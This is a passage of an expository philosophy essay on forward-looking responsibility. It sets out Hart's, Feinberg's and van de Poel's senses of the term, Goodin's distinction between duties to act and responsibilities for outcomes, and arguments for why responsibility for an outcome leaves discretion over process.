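# Forward-looking responsibility: the obligation to secure an outcome and the freedom to choose how

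## What does it mean to be responsible for something that has not happened yet?

Forward-looking responsibility, also called prospective responsibility, is responsibility for something that has not happened yet. A captain is responsible for a ship's safe arrival, and a parent for making sure a child gets enough to eat. The responsible person has an obligation to secure a certain outcome, and usually has some freedom to choose how. Philosophers contrast this with backward-looking (or retrospective) responsibility, which concerns what has already happened, such as who should answer for a shipwreck, who deserves blame for it, and who has to pay. Most philosophical writing on responsibility deals with the backward-looking kind. Björnsson and Brülde, in *Normative responsibilities*, find it surprising that the forward-looking kind has received so little attention, since people attribute such responsibilities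 to one another all the time.

The English word "responsible" covers both kinds and a good deal else besides. One evening in one household is enough to show the range.

### The senses of "responsible"

Anna and Tom's four-year-old son goes to bed one night without supper because a power cut has put the cooker out of action. The power cut can be called responsible for the missed meal in the sense of *cause*, which applies to storms and blown fuses as well as people. Anna is responsible for her actions in the sense of *capacity*, because she is an adult of sound mind who can weigh reasons and act on them. It was her turn to cook, so supper was her responsibility as a *task*. She and Tom are also responsible in the sense of *obligation*, because as parents they morally ought to see to it that their son eats, whoever's turn it is to cook. Friends call Anna a responsible mother, meaning that she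 has the *virtue* of taking such things seriously.

Other senses of responsibility apply once the meal has failed to appear. Tom may ask Anna what happened and expect an answer (*accountability*). If she could have made sandwiches but watched television instead, she deserves blame (*blameworthiness*). Someone also has to put things right, perhaps by getting up at eleven to make toast. This obligation to remedy a harm or compensate for it is *liability*.

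Accountability does not always end in blame. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, distinguishes two ways a rational agent can answer for what she did. She can offer a justification by showing that she had sufficient reason to act as she did. Anna has one if a surgeon had told her to keep the boy's stomach empty before an operation. Or she can offer an excuse by admitting that the act was not justified but giving good reasons for the fear or confusion in which she acted. In both cases Tom was right to ask, even though Anna may not be to blame.

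The best-known classification of these senses comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart told the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew (*role-responsibility*). He was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms (*causal responsibility*). Doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions (*capacity-responsibility*), and a court found him criminally responsible for his negligence (*liability-responsibility*). Hart also noticed that when people talk about a living person, they say he *was* responsible for a loss if they mean that he caused it, and that he *is* responsible if they mean that he is liable for it.

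Role-responsibility is the only one of Hart's four kinds of responsibility that is forward-looking. A person has it when they hold a distinctive place in a social organisation that comes with duties to provide for the welfare of others or to advance the organisation's aims in some specific way. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. But he thought that nobody would normally speak of a "responsibility" when an officer orders a soldier to present arms or pick up litter. He was unsure why, but his best guess was that responsibilities are relatively complex or extensive duties, which demand care and attention over a long period.

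Parents and captains have long, complex tasks, but a task probably doesn't need to be long or complex to be someone's responsibility. Björnsson and Brülde argue that people naturally speak of responsibilities for very simple actions too, if enough is at stake. Pressing one button at the right moment may be someone's responsibility if a life depends on it.

Hart also seems to have misclassified the virtue of responsibility. He described a responsible person as one disposed to take his duties seriously, and discussed this sense under role-responsibility. Karin Boxer, in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, argues that it is a separate sense because the word works differently in the two uses. Someone may be morally or legally responsible for a child's meals, but nobody is praised as a "legally responsible parent". The opposites also differ. A stranger is non-responsible for the child's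 supper, whereas a parent who forgets it every week is irresponsible, and she can be irresponsible only because the supper was her responsibility. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, argues that the virtue also differs from the capacity to respond to moral demands, because adults praise consistently well-behaved young children as responsible before the children fully have that capacity, and some adults who fully have it behave badly.

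Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, compiled his own catalogue of ten or eleven senses in the same decade, independently of Hart. Gardner thinks Feinberg could have cut them down to Hart's four or five, since many record shades of English usage that have little philosophical interest. Feinberg and Hart disagreed more deeply about how the senses are related. Feinberg held that one sense is logically prior and that the others can be understood only through it, while Hart thought the connections were associations that had grown up in the language, so that each sense can be understood separately.

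Feinberg's list includes "responsibility for the future", which corresponds roughly to Hart's role-responsibility. In Gardner's example, an insurer is responsible for paying for storm damage to a house, although no one has done wrong. Lawyers call the insurer "liable", which can mislead because this liability does not follow from anyone's misconduct, as liability in the backward-looking sense usually does.

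### Looking forward and looking back

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, classifies the meanings of responsibility partly by whether they concern the future or the past. He published his classification in 2011 and set it out again in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), a book he wrote with Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. Of the nine meanings he lists, four are descriptive: cause, task, capacity and authority, as when someone is "responsible for the project" because she is in charge of it. The other five are normative, meaning that they evaluate a person or prescribe something to her. Obligation and virtue are mainly forward-looking, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability are mainly backward-looking. By listing blameworthiness and liability separately, van de Poel distinguishes deserving blame from having to make amends, which Hart had grouped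 together under liability-responsibility.

The senses of responsibility do not divide perfectly by time, and van de Poel does not claim that they do. Liability and accountability are called backward-looking because they usually arise from something that has already occurred, even though the liable person has yet to pay damages and the accountable person has yet to give her account. Responsibility as a virtue is both forward-looking and backward-looking, since a responsible person also accepts blame where it is due.

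The same agent often has both forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel describes a shipping company that deserves blame for a disaster because it had not taken measures it was responsible for taking, such as hiring qualified staff and inspecting its equipment. Failure to fulfill a forward-looking responsibility is thus a common ground for backward-looking responsibility, though further conditions have to hold before anyone may fairly hold the company to account.

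### Owing it to someone to see to it

Van de Poel defines A as forward-looking responsible to B for X when A owes it to B to see to it that X. In the household case, A is Anna and X is her son having enough to eat.

A has to be an agent who can have obligations. A is normally a person, but people also attribute responsibilities to companies, to states and to a child's parents jointly.

On van de Poel's account, X can be several things, including an action or a whole area of authority. The distinctive case, and the one that matters for captains and parents, is when X is an outcome. Anna must then "see to it that" the boy is fed, but she need not cook for him herself. Björnsson and Brülde describe parents as having to feed their children well or to see to it that someone else does. A grandmother could make the boy soup, or he could have lunch at a nursery. If Anna does cook, but makes something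 the boy cannot eat, she has not met her responsibility.

B is whoever A owes this to, which may be an individual, a group or a body such as a court or a board of directors. The legal philosopher Antony Duff had already argued that normative responsibility always has this third place, so that one is responsible *for* something *to* someone. Anna owes it to her son to make sure he eats. She may also owe it to Tom, because they agreed to share the work, and the law may make her answerable to the state. One person can therefore have several responsibilities to different people at once, and these can conflict. An engineer may owe it to her employer to finish a bridge by June and to the public to make sure it stands, and in May she may find that she cannot do both.

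B is often the person who gains from X, but not always. Suppose that Anna and Tom go out, and the student who is babysitting promises them that their son will have his supper at six. The boy benefits, but the student made the promise to his parents, so only they can change its terms or release her from it, for instance by calling to say that they will bring pizza home. The boy cannot release her by saying that he would rather have biscuits. Arguably, anyone alone with a small child also owes something to the child, whatever the parents have arranged. In that case the student has two responsibilities with nearly the same content, and the parents can release her from only one of them.

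Björnsson and Brülde's own definition does not include B. On their view, a responsibility for something is a moral requirement to *care* about how well it goes with that thing in a certain respect, to a certain degree and within certain constraints. To care is to be disposed to notice relevant information and act on it. This does not require warm feelings, so the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could care about a child. Their definition suits responsibilities that are hard to describe as owed to anyone in particular, such as one for the climate. It also makes explicit that responsibilities vary in weight. A father who must choose between protecting his child's health and returning a library book on time is responsible for both, but much more for the first. Van de Poel's three-place formula shows more clearly who may complain when X does not come about, and who may waive the obligation.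 One can accept that formula and add that the obligation has limits and a weight.

In ordinary English, people often use "obligation", "duty" and "responsibility" interchangeably. An *obligation* is anything that morality or the law requires a person to do or to secure. Duties and responsibilities are both obligations, but a *duty*, in the narrow sense, is an obligation to perform or refrain from a specified action, whereas *a responsibility* is an obligation to see to it that an outcome does or does not come about, whoever performs the actions that lead to it. This distinction comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin; Hart used "duty" for both. The *process* is the actions, methods and division of work that produce the outcome. *Discretion* is the freedom, within limits, to choose among the permissible ways of meeting an obligation.

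### Having a task and having an obligation

Tasks closely resemble responsibilities in this sense. People usually describe a task, too, as seeing to it that something is the case, and the person with the task is often morally obliged to carry it out. A train driver has the task of driving the train, and because the passengers depend on him, he is also obliged to get them to their destination safely.

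But having a task does not by itself create a moral obligation to carry it out. A torturer's superiors may give him a list of prisoners and a deadline for their confessions, and the rules of his service may allow them to demand an explanation if he falls behind. This does not make him morally obligated to obtain the confessions. Van de Poel gives the example of Adolf Eichmann, whose task was to see to it that the transports of Jews to the concentration camps ran effectively. Eichmann had no moral obligation to do this, and van de Poel adds that he might even have had an obligation to see to it that the transports did not run effectively, because they served a plan of extermination.

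"This is your responsibility" can be true as a description of a person's job but false as a moral claim. An organisation can create the task by writing it into a contract, but a moral obligation requires a moral ground and an outcome that is permissible to bring about.

### How people acquire responsibilities

The clearest source of responsibility for a future outcome is a promise or a contract. A guest who has agreed to bring the wine to a picnic is responsible for there being wine. Björnsson and Brülde treat voluntary agreement as a source of responsibility "other things being equal". The same qualification applies to every source they discuss, because stronger considerations can outweigh any of them.

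Roles are less simple. If being captain just *means* having certain responsibilities, the role cannot also explain why the captain has them. Björnsson and Brülde suggest that a role can be a source of responsibilities when laws or social norms define it independently. The holder then has the responsibilities because the norms are just, or because she accepted them when she took the position. A role under unjust norms that nobody accepted would provide neither ground, which agrees with the verdict on the torturer.

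Creating a danger also gives a person, other things being equal, a responsibility to prevent the harm it threatens. Björnsson and Brülde think that causing the danger might be enough to some degree even without fault, though they regard this as more open to dispute than the case of a person who caused it culpably.

Having power over what happens to a vulnerable person can make someone responsible for her, even if he has done nothing beforehand. If a child is drowning and only one passer-by can reach her, he is responsible for saving her, although he did not push her in, made no promise and has no job that requires it. Where several people could help, Björnsson and Brülde consider who is most likely to succeed and who would have to sacrifice least. Too great a sacrifice can also remove the responsibility. A passer-by who could save the child only by risking his own life may not be responsible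 for saving her, even if nobody else has a better chance.

Most parents are responsible for their children on several of these grounds. They brought a helpless being into existence, they usually accepted the role, and the child depends on them more than on anyone else. Parental responsibility is harder to explain when some of these grounds are missing. *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?* (2008), a paper on disputed moral parenthood, starts from "accidental fathers", men who took every precaution expected of them but whose partners became pregnant anyway. These men did not agree to become fathers and were not careless, so general principles for assigning responsibility fit badly with the practice of assigning parental responsibilities to them. Björnsson and Brülde suggest that blamelessly causing a situation might be enough to make someone responsible for it, which would give the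 practice a defence. Otherwise, an accidental father's responsibility needs some other ground, such as a just social norm that parents support their offspring.

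## How does a responsibility differ from a duty?

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin defines the distinction between duties to act and responsibilities for outcomes more exactly. His chapter on it first appeared in 1986 as an article called "Responsibilities". The distinction may seem too small to matter, because most actions have outcomes and most outcomes need someone to act.

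### Goodin's formula

For Goodin, duties and responsibilities are both obligations of the form

*A ought to see to it that X*,

where A is an agent and X is a state of affairs. They differ in what X contains. In a duty, X is "A does φ" or "A refrains from φ", where φ is a specific action. In a responsibility, X contains no specific action by A.

X, the outcome A is responsible for, may include other people's actions. A military commander has to see to it that his troops attack the enemy's fortifications, and a policeman has to see to it that people refrain from crime. X can also mention A, provided that it only sets A a goal. An advocate of self-improvement might hold that Anna ought to see to it that her talents develop fully, but leave her to decide whether to take piano lessons or learn Greek. Usually, though, X mentions no agent at all. Goodin's main example is "the dog is fed", and he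 points out that the passive voice is significant because all that matters is that the dog, Fido, gets his food. His owner may feed him, someone else may do it, or Fido may find food in the neighbours' dustbins.

An owner who is responsible for feeding his dog must *see to it* that the dog eats. On Goodin's account, this means at least that he satisfies himself that some process will get the dog fed, checks from time to time that it is still working, and changes or replaces it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. If the dog has already eaten next door, the owner has nothing to do that evening, but he cannot claim to have discharged his responsibility if he never checked whether the dog was hungry. Goodin thinks people would call such an owner irresponsible, which is a more serious charge than failing to produce the result and applies even if the dog gets fed by luck.

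Duties include a similar requirement. Someone who does the right thing by accident, or because a hypnotist planted the suggestion, has not done his duty in the fullest sense, because he did not do it consciously and on purpose. Someone with a duty has to see to it that he does the act, and he can choose how, for instance by setting an alarm or asking a friend to remind him. Goodin therefore classes this part of a duty as a responsibility, so on his analysis every duty contains a small responsibility.

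### The captain under each reading

*Moral Responsibilities and Duties*, a blog post that builds on Goodin's analysis, applies the formula to a higher-stakes case than Fido's, in which a ship's captain has to keep her ship clear of icebergs. The captain is an example from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when the welfare of others comes under a person's control, that person is also obliged to look after it.

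Suppose the ship is nearing an ice field at midnight. If the owners have ordered the captain to take the wheel herself and hold a heading of 240 degrees until four, she has a duty, so she ought to see to it that *she steers that heading for four hours*. If they have told her only to keep the ship off the ice, she has a responsibility, so she ought to see to it that *the ship does not hit an iceberg*.

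A duty and a responsibility differ in what counts as compliance. If the captain holds 240 degrees for four hours and the ship strikes an iceberg that has drifted into its path, she has done her duty, but she had a responsibility to avoid that outcome. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), writes that a person can follow the rules of morality and still not discharge her responsibilities, because she has not achieved an outcome that she could feasibly have achieved. Because of this feasibility condition, Young's wording leaves open whether the captain fell short if nobody could have detected the iceberg.

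If the captain falls asleep and a current carries the ship safely past the ice, she has met neither obligation, because she did not see to the ship's safety.

A duty and a responsibility also differ in who may act. Only the captain can fulfil the duty, so if the first officer takes the wheel, the captain has disobeyed her orders even if he steers perfectly. Under the responsibility, she may give him the wheel, provided she makes sure he steers clear of the ice.

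Not every obligation towards someone's welfare allows this. In an earlier chapter of the same book, Goodin remarks that most people would think a parent who made sure his child was well fed by giving it up for adoption had failed in his obligations or repudiated them. Governments and whole peoples are different. Goodin thinks that if the Dutch could get the Americans to pay for Holland's flood defences, they would have discharged their obligations to protect one another splendidly. Presumably parents owe their children their own care as well as enough food, so parenthood combines responsibilities with duties that nobody else can do for them.

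The captain's duty ends at four o'clock, even if there is more ice ahead, but her responsibility lasts until the ship is out of danger, which could be at two or at noon the next day. Some duties also last a long time, such as a duty never to leave the bridge at sea. But such a duty requires the same conduct throughout, whereas a responsibility may require something different every hour as the ice moves.

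Goodin adds that people either discharge a duty or fail to, but can discharge a responsibility more or less completely. He reasons that when results are what count, one result can partly substitute for another, whereas nothing can substitute for the act a duty requires. Some responsibilities have a *fixed target*, such as a well-fed dog, which an owner can reach or even exceed. Others have a *receding target*, an ideal that nobody can fully attain, such as a perfectly educated child. An all-or-nothing obligation to reach such an ideal would make no sense because it would demand the impossible, but it makes sense to ask how close a parent has come.

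The least secure part of Goodin's contrast is the claim that responsibilities can be partly fulfilled and duties cannot. Someone responsible for keeping a ship from hitting icebergs has not partly succeeded if it hits one. A teacher who ought to mark thirty essays by Friday and marks twenty-eight has come closer to doing her duty than a colleague who marks none. Goodin could answer that she has thirty small duties and has done twenty-eight of them, but by the same reasoning a kennel owner with thirty dogs has thirty small responsibilities. Whether an obligation can be partly fulfilled seems to depend more on its content than on whether it concerns an action or an outcome.

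### Discretion and burden

Goodin regards discretion as the crucial difference. The holder of a responsibility has to reach the goal, but may choose between actions that would have the same overall consequences. He cites Joel Feinberg for a similar view, and Young also takes the contrast from Feinberg. In her account of it, duties and responsibilities both involve a burden and an obligation, so someone who fulfills a responsibility is not merely being generous. "Unlike duties, however, responsibilities carry considerable discretion", she writes. The holder must fulfill them, but she judges how to do so based on what the responsibility is for and what she is capable of.

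Young uses the contrast to describe what she calls political responsibility, which people share for changing social arrangements that produce injustice, such as those that lead to sweatshop labour. She calls it "relatively open with regard to the actions that count as taking up the responsibility". People who want to improve conditions in clothing factories may, for example, work through the state or other organisations. But they must do something, just as the captain must avoid the ice but may choose the route around it.

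Duties leave some discretion too. A captain whose duty is to steer may stand or sit, and may correct her heading every minute or every five. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* quotes the philosopher R. S. Downie's comparison of social roles to musical scores. Some composers write down every note and nuance, while others write only a bass line and leave the performer to supply the harmony and melody. Scores can fall anywhere between these extremes, and so can people's obligations. The amount of discretion therefore cannot separate a responsibility from a duty. A sharper test, from Goodin's formula, is whether X is an action of A's own.

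### Duties that follow from responsibilities

*Moral Responsibilities and Duties* argues that responsibilities are more basic than duties and provide the grounds for them. In its example, a mother leaves her baby strapped into his car seat in a locked car while she has her nails done. She is responsible for protecting him from harm. Leaving him alone in the car puts him at risk of serious harm, so she has a duty not to do it. She would be open to blame even if he slept soundly until she returned.

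This derivation explains the content of the mother's duty. She has no duty to take the baby into the shop with her, because she could also protect him by leaving him with a grandparent or a babysitter, or presumably by having her nails done another day. She has a duty not to leave him alone in the car because doing so would not protect him.

Goodin considers what happens when only one adequate option is left. If the mother has to be at the shop and nobody else can look after the baby, her responsibility seems to become a duty to take him with her. Goodin thinks this duty differs from one that does not rest on a result, because it depends on circumstances. If the grandmother turns up, taking the baby to the shop becomes optional again. Looking for such an alternative is not wrong and may even be commendable. But if the mother had promised the baby's father that she would keep the child with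 her all afternoon, she would have a duty that does not rest only on the child's safety, and looking for a babysitter would be an attempt to get out of it.

One can test whether a duty comes from a responsibility by asking whether the duty would lapse if the outcome were secure without it. A rule that a nurse must check a patient's breathing every ten minutes probably rests on a responsibility for the patient's safety, and is no longer needed if a reliable monitor does the checking. The nurse may still have to follow the rule until the hospital changes it, because her contract gives her a separate duty to follow hospital rules.

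Not every duty seems to rest on a responsibility. Someone who borrows a book and promises to return it on Friday has a duty to do so, but deriving that duty from a responsibility to ensure that the lender has his books seems strained. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* itself distinguishes obligations that arise from roles, which it defines by their ends, from those that arise from contracts, which require one party to do a particular thing for another. Its claim that responsibilities are more basic than duties fits parents, captains and doctors much better than borrowers.

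### Restating one as the other

An obvious objection to Goodin's distinction is that anyone can rewrite a duty as a responsibility, or a responsibility as a duty. The captain's duty to steer becomes an obligation to secure the outcome "that the captain steers". Her responsibility to avoid the ice becomes an obligation to perform one of many actions, such as turning to port, turning to starboard, stopping the engines or telling the officer to turn. If both rewritings keep the meaning, the distinction is only one of style.

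Goodin accepts half of this, since he puts both duties and responsibilities in the form "A ought to see to it that X". The remaining difference can be shown using a branch of logic that studies the phrase "sees to it that". The logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed it in the 1980s, and John Horty later used it to analyse obligations. Logicians shorten the phrase to "stit" and write *[A stit: X]* for "A sees to it that X".

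The logic represents the future as a tree, in which many possible futures branch off from the present moment. An agent cannot pick a single future, because much depends on other people and on chance. But each of her available choices rules some futures out and leaves others open. In a version that Horty uses, *[A stit: X]* is true when two conditions hold:

- X is true in every future that A's choice leaves open.
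- X is false in at least one future that was possible before she chose.

Because of the second condition, nobody can see to it that two and two make four.

In a simplified example, a captain can turn, stop, or hold her course. The ship is safe in every future in which she turns or stops. If she holds her course, the ship hits the ice in some futures, while in others the ice drifts away. Turning and stopping are therefore both ways of seeing to it that the ship is safe. If she holds her course and the ice drifts away, "the ship is safe" is true but *[captain stit: the ship is safe]* is false. This matches Goodin's point that X may come about without A having seen to it.

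A duty to perform an action can also be written as an outcome, such as "the captain turns the ship", but this outcome already describes something that she sees to. In this logic, *[A stit: [A stit: X]]* is equivalent to *[A stit: X]*, so saying that she sees to it that she turns the ship adds nothing to saying that she turns it. "The ship is safe", however, can be true when the captain has seen to nothing. So even when both obligations are written as outcomes, they differ in whether X could come true without A's doing anything. For a duty to perform an action, it could not. "The ship turns" could come true without the captain's doing anything, but it expresses a different obligation, which she could meet by telling the officer to turn the wheel.

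Rewriting the responsibility as a list of actions works a little better. At any one moment, "turn or stop" may cover exactly the choices that would keep the ship safe. But the list is correct only because of the outcome and the facts at that moment. If the engines jam, "stop" has to be removed, and if a tug comes within reach, "call the tug" has to be added. Someone who knew the list but not the outcome could not tell which changes to make. For a whole voyage, the list would need complete plans covering every change in the weather, which nobody could write down. The list and the responsibility may be equivalent in principle, but drawing up the list requires already knowing what the captain is responsible for.

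The logic is less useful for deciding when the captain has done enough. Under it, she sees to something only if her choice guarantees it, and no choice she makes in port guarantees a safe arrival. It also assumes that agents choose independently, so nothing the captain chooses now can settle what the officer chooses at the same moment. On a strict reading, she could therefore never see to it that he steers clear of the ice as she speaks. Yet Goodin's main examples include responsibilities for what others do. In his own account, A sees to something by making sure that a suitable process is at work and continuing to check on it. This requires less than a guarantee and is closer to what owners expect of captains.

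### Duties and responsibilities in everyday speech

People who distinguish a "duty" from a "responsibility" may have a difference other than Goodin's in mind. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* uses two sentences to show that English speakers hear a contrast: "Obeying the law is a civic duty" and "Voting is a civic responsibility". But the contrast it finds is between what the police and the courts enforce and what citizens (at least in the United States) do voluntarily. By Goodin's test, voting is a duty if it is an obligation at all, because the citizen herself has to vote. Her brother cannot discharge the obligation by voting in her place. The example therefore doesn't support Goodin's distinction between actions and outcomes.

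In everyday speech, people also use "responsibilities" for both duties and responsibilities. Young (2005) observes in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that when people say a teacher has certain responsibilities, they mean that she should carry out her activities in a morally appropriate way and aim for certain outcomes. A school's list of a teacher's "responsibilities" might include both taking the register at nine, which is a duty in Goodin's sense, and making sure that the children can read by the summer.

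An obligation involving a single simple act can be either a duty or a responsibility. In Björnsson and Brülde's case of the life-saving button, the person has a duty, in Goodin's terms, if she must see to it that she presses the button, and a responsibility if she must see to it that the patient lives. The sentence "it was her responsibility to press the button" could describe either. One way to tell which she has is to ask whether she would have met her obligation if a colleague had pressed the button first.

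*Moral Responsibilities and Duties* acknowledges that ordinary language does not always mark the difference between a responsibility and a duty, and adopts the distinction as a convention. The distinction does not depend on usage, because the captain's two sets of orders show that there are two kinds of obligation, which differ in who may act and in what counts as success. A person who wants to know which kind she has should look at the content of the obligation, whatever her employer calls it.

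### Is it a consequentialist idea?

Goodin opens his chapter by pairing responsibilities with consequentialist ethics and duties with deontological ethics. *Consequentialism* is the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, judges results by how much they benefit everyone concerned. *Deontology* holds that some actions are required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. If the pairing were strict, anyone who said that the captain has a responsibility for her passengers, in Goodin's sense, would be taking the consequentialist side in an old dispute.

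Goodin uses the pairing to answer an objection to utilitarianism. Critics say the theory cannot explain why particular people have special obligations, since it requires everyone to promote everyone's good. He replies that only some special obligations are a problem. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, Jim can save the rest of a group of captives from execution by shooting one of them himself. If Jim has a duty not to kill, he breaks it by shooting, however many he saves. An obligation to see to it that as few people as possible die would permit the shot and might require it. Obligations to secure an outcome fit utilitarianism, and Goodin thinks public officials usually have obligations of this kind. On his view, everyone shares the responsibility for producing good results. Parts of it should be assigned to particular people whenever that would produce more good, but everyone shares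 the blame if this division of labour fails.

Murakami (2025), in the Japanese study *Robert Goodin's Utilitarian Theory of Responsibility*, considers it essential to read Goodin's account of responsibility together with his utilitarianism. This seems right as a way of understanding Goodin, because responsibilities allow his utilitarianism to give different people different obligations. But one can use the formula "A ought to see to it that X" without being a utilitarian, because it does not state *why* A ought to. The student who promised Anna and Tom that their son would have his supper at six has a responsibility because she promised, and a deontologist can accept this. A consequentialist and a deontologist may agree that the captain must bring her passengers home, and disagree only about whether she should abandon them to save more people on another ship.

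A definition of deontology that Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, takes from John Rawls allows for this. According to Rawls, a theory is deontological if it either does not define the good independently of the right, or does not treat right action as maximising the good. A theory that required the captain to get these passengers safely to port, but not to produce the most good overall, would therefore still be deontological. Kant's imperfect duties, which require people to adopt ends such as the happiness of others, are a well-known example of obligations directed at ends in a deontological theory. Goodin concludes that the two schools have less to disagree about than people commonly suppose. Where deontologists would assign a duty, consequentialists would often have good reason to assign a responsibility, with much the same practical results.

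Herman, a Kantian philosopher, also rejects the picture of duty that Goodin's pairing relies on. She thinks modern deontologists have too often treated a moral requirement as something a person satisfies with a single correct choice. She argues that many duties instead extend over time and direct a person's attention to a value as circumstances change.

Herman's example is a dentist who talks to his patient as he works. He warns her when something will hurt and offers to numb the area if the pain becomes too much. She agreed to the treatment beforehand, and the talking may not reduce the pain, but it gives her a continuing say in what happens to her. Towards the end of a long procedure she may be tired of being consulted and just want it to be over, and then the dentist should stop talking and finish the work. On Herman's view, he has acted throughout on one duty, to recognise the patient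 as someone with authority over her own treatment, rather than on a reason to talk and a separate, later reason to stop.

This counts against Goodin's claim that a duty demands a specific action that a person either does or doesn't do. The dentist has to use judgment throughout the treatment, much as the captain does for as long as there is ice. But the dentist doesn't have a responsibility in Goodin's sense either, because he could not meet his obligation by getting the teeth repaired in whatever way worked. How he treats the patient while he works is part of what he owes her.

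## Why does responsibility for an outcome leave a choice of process?

A captain who must keep her ship off the ice can usually choose her own course, and Goodin regards this freedom as the crucial difference between a responsibility and a duty. But the freedom needs explaining, because whoever assigns a responsibility could also add instructions, as the ship's owners could by setting the captain's route and speed. The four main arguments for leaving the process to her rest on the logic of obligation, the limits of foresight, the ownership of a project, and the purpose of the obligation. They do not all justify the same amount of freedom.

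### Naming an outcome does not name an act

The logical argument follows from Goodin's formula, which specifies an outcome but no action by A. Most outcomes can come about in several ways. Anna must do something that gets her son fed, but it does not follow that she must cook.

A person responsible for an outcome is not necessarily free to use any method she likes. Suppose a courier has to get a blood sample to a hospital by noon, and can arrive in time only by taking the motorway or driving through a crowded pedestrian precinct. Either route would meet her responsibility for the delivery, but she may not drive through the precinct, because she also has an obligation not to endanger people. If the motorway closes, she has no permissible way to deliver on time.

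The dispatcher could have told her both to deliver the sample by noon and to take the motorway. She would then have had a duty to take the motorway as well as a responsibility for the delivery, without contradiction. So the logical argument shows that an outcome alone does not determine the process, but it gives the dispatcher no reason to leave the process open.

### Nobody can list the right act for every case

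One reason is that the dispatcher does not know enough. Hart made an argument of this kind in *Discretion*, an essay written in 1956 and published in 2013. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart thought that any legal system needs discretion because people who try to regulate the future have imperfect information and an imperfect understanding of their own aims.

Shipowners who write sailing orders in March do not know where the ice will be in April. They could write "if there is ice to the west, pass to the east", but they would also need orders for fog, a damaged rudder, a distress call from another ship, and combinations of these. Ten circumstances that may or may not arise make 1,024 combinations.

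A less obvious problem is that people may not fully understand their own aims. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park, made by someone thinking of cars and buses. When a child brings an electric toy car, somebody has to decide how much peace and quiet to give up for children's pleasure, which the rule-maker may never have considered. Similarly, the owners may want their ship to arrive safely and soon without having decided how many days' delay they would accept to avoid a small risk, and more information about the ice would not settle that.

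In *Dworkin as Quixote*, a 1975 article on judges' discretion, Reynolds finds the same idea in ordinary speech. When people tell someone to use his discretion, they agree with him on the results they want and trust him to pursue them, because the situation is too unusual for them to work out adequate instructions beforehand. They can still complain if he uses his discretion badly.

On this epistemic argument, the case for discretion depends on who knows what, and when. It is strong for a captain who is out of contact for weeks. It is much weaker if the owners can see the ice as well as she can and send new orders every hour, because they no longer need to list anything in advance. The argument also requires the person responsible to know more, when the time comes, than the person giving the instructions. Even if the evening is unpredictable, a babysitter who has never met Anna's son probably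 knows less than Anna about what he will eat.

### Ed and the dormitory

Another argument holds even if the person responsible knows no more than anyone else. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) describes a building contractor, Ed, who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. The contract requires him to follow the architect's very detailed specifications but leaves most of his actions open. He chooses the subcontractors, orders the materials and schedules the deliveries.

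Adams thinks that by putting Ed in charge, the college gave him something like a share in the ownership of the project. Ed has his own aims for it, such as making a profit and keeping his good name, and if he is worth hiring, he also cares about the building for its own sake. A main part of his ownership is his freedom to pursue the project in his own way. He also owns the risks of his decisions, so if one turns out badly, the result is his too.

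In Adams's story, an unlikely series of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays Ed's suppliers and subcontractors, and the dormitory is far from finished on 15 August. Ed owes the college an apology and an explanation, and he may lose part of his payment even though he acted sensibly throughout. (Adams mainly wants to defend this kind of responsibility without fault, which is a separate question.) If Ed had finished on time, he would not have had to justify how he did the work.

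Ed's freedom and his answerability support each other. His decisions could go wrong at the college's expense, so the college has more reason to leave them to him if he will explain himself and bear some of the loss. More generally, Adams says that accepting responsibility for bad outcomes helps to make people's freedom tolerable to others whom their risks may affect. Ed's freedom also makes it fairer to hold him answerable, because the risky decisions were his own. If the college had insisted on a roofing firm that Ed did not want, and the firm had gone bankrupt in July, he could reasonably say that the college had taken that risk. Adams also holds that Ed is responsible for more than his subcontractors are, because he can coordinate the whole job and try to get it finished on time, while a plumber controls only the plumbing.

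The college gives up control because Ed will answer for the result, and Ed agrees to answer for it because he has control and stands to be paid. Justifying his freedom by his answerability, and his answerability by his freedom, therefore need not be circular. Adams quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought it fair that a person who stands to gain from an uncertain situation he partly controls should also bear the losses. Equally, Ed could object to a contract that made him pay for delays but gave him no reasonable chance of a profit.

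The ownership argument fits contractors better than captains. Money can make up for much of the harm that a late dormitory causes, but no penalty on a captain could compensate passengers who drown. The fact that she must answer for the outcome therefore gives passengers less reason to accept her freedom, and they may reasonably want limits on it before they sail.

It fits people who never agreed to their responsibility even less well. Adams discusses slaves forced to care for their masters' children. He thinks such a carer could have a morally compelling responsibility for the child's well-being, because the child needed and depended on her. But she had not agreed to the work, and her masters could dictate how she did it. A person can therefore be responsible for an outcome without the freedom Ed has.

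### Herman on imperfect duties

Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties raises a similar question about freedom. Perfect duties forbid specific kinds of conduct, such as lying or breaking promises. An *imperfect duty* requires a person to have a certain end but does not fix what she must do to pursue it. The standard example is beneficence, the duty to help others. In *Obligatory Ends*, Herman explains that Kant recognised two ends that everyone must have, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Such requirements apply first to a person's ends and only secondarily to her actions.

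Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, holds that imperfect duties allow discretion because they could not achieve their purpose without it. She rejects the explanation philosophers often give, that this latitude is a concession to the person who has the duty. On that explanation, there is always more need than one person can meet, so morality would take over that person's life if they could never decline to help.

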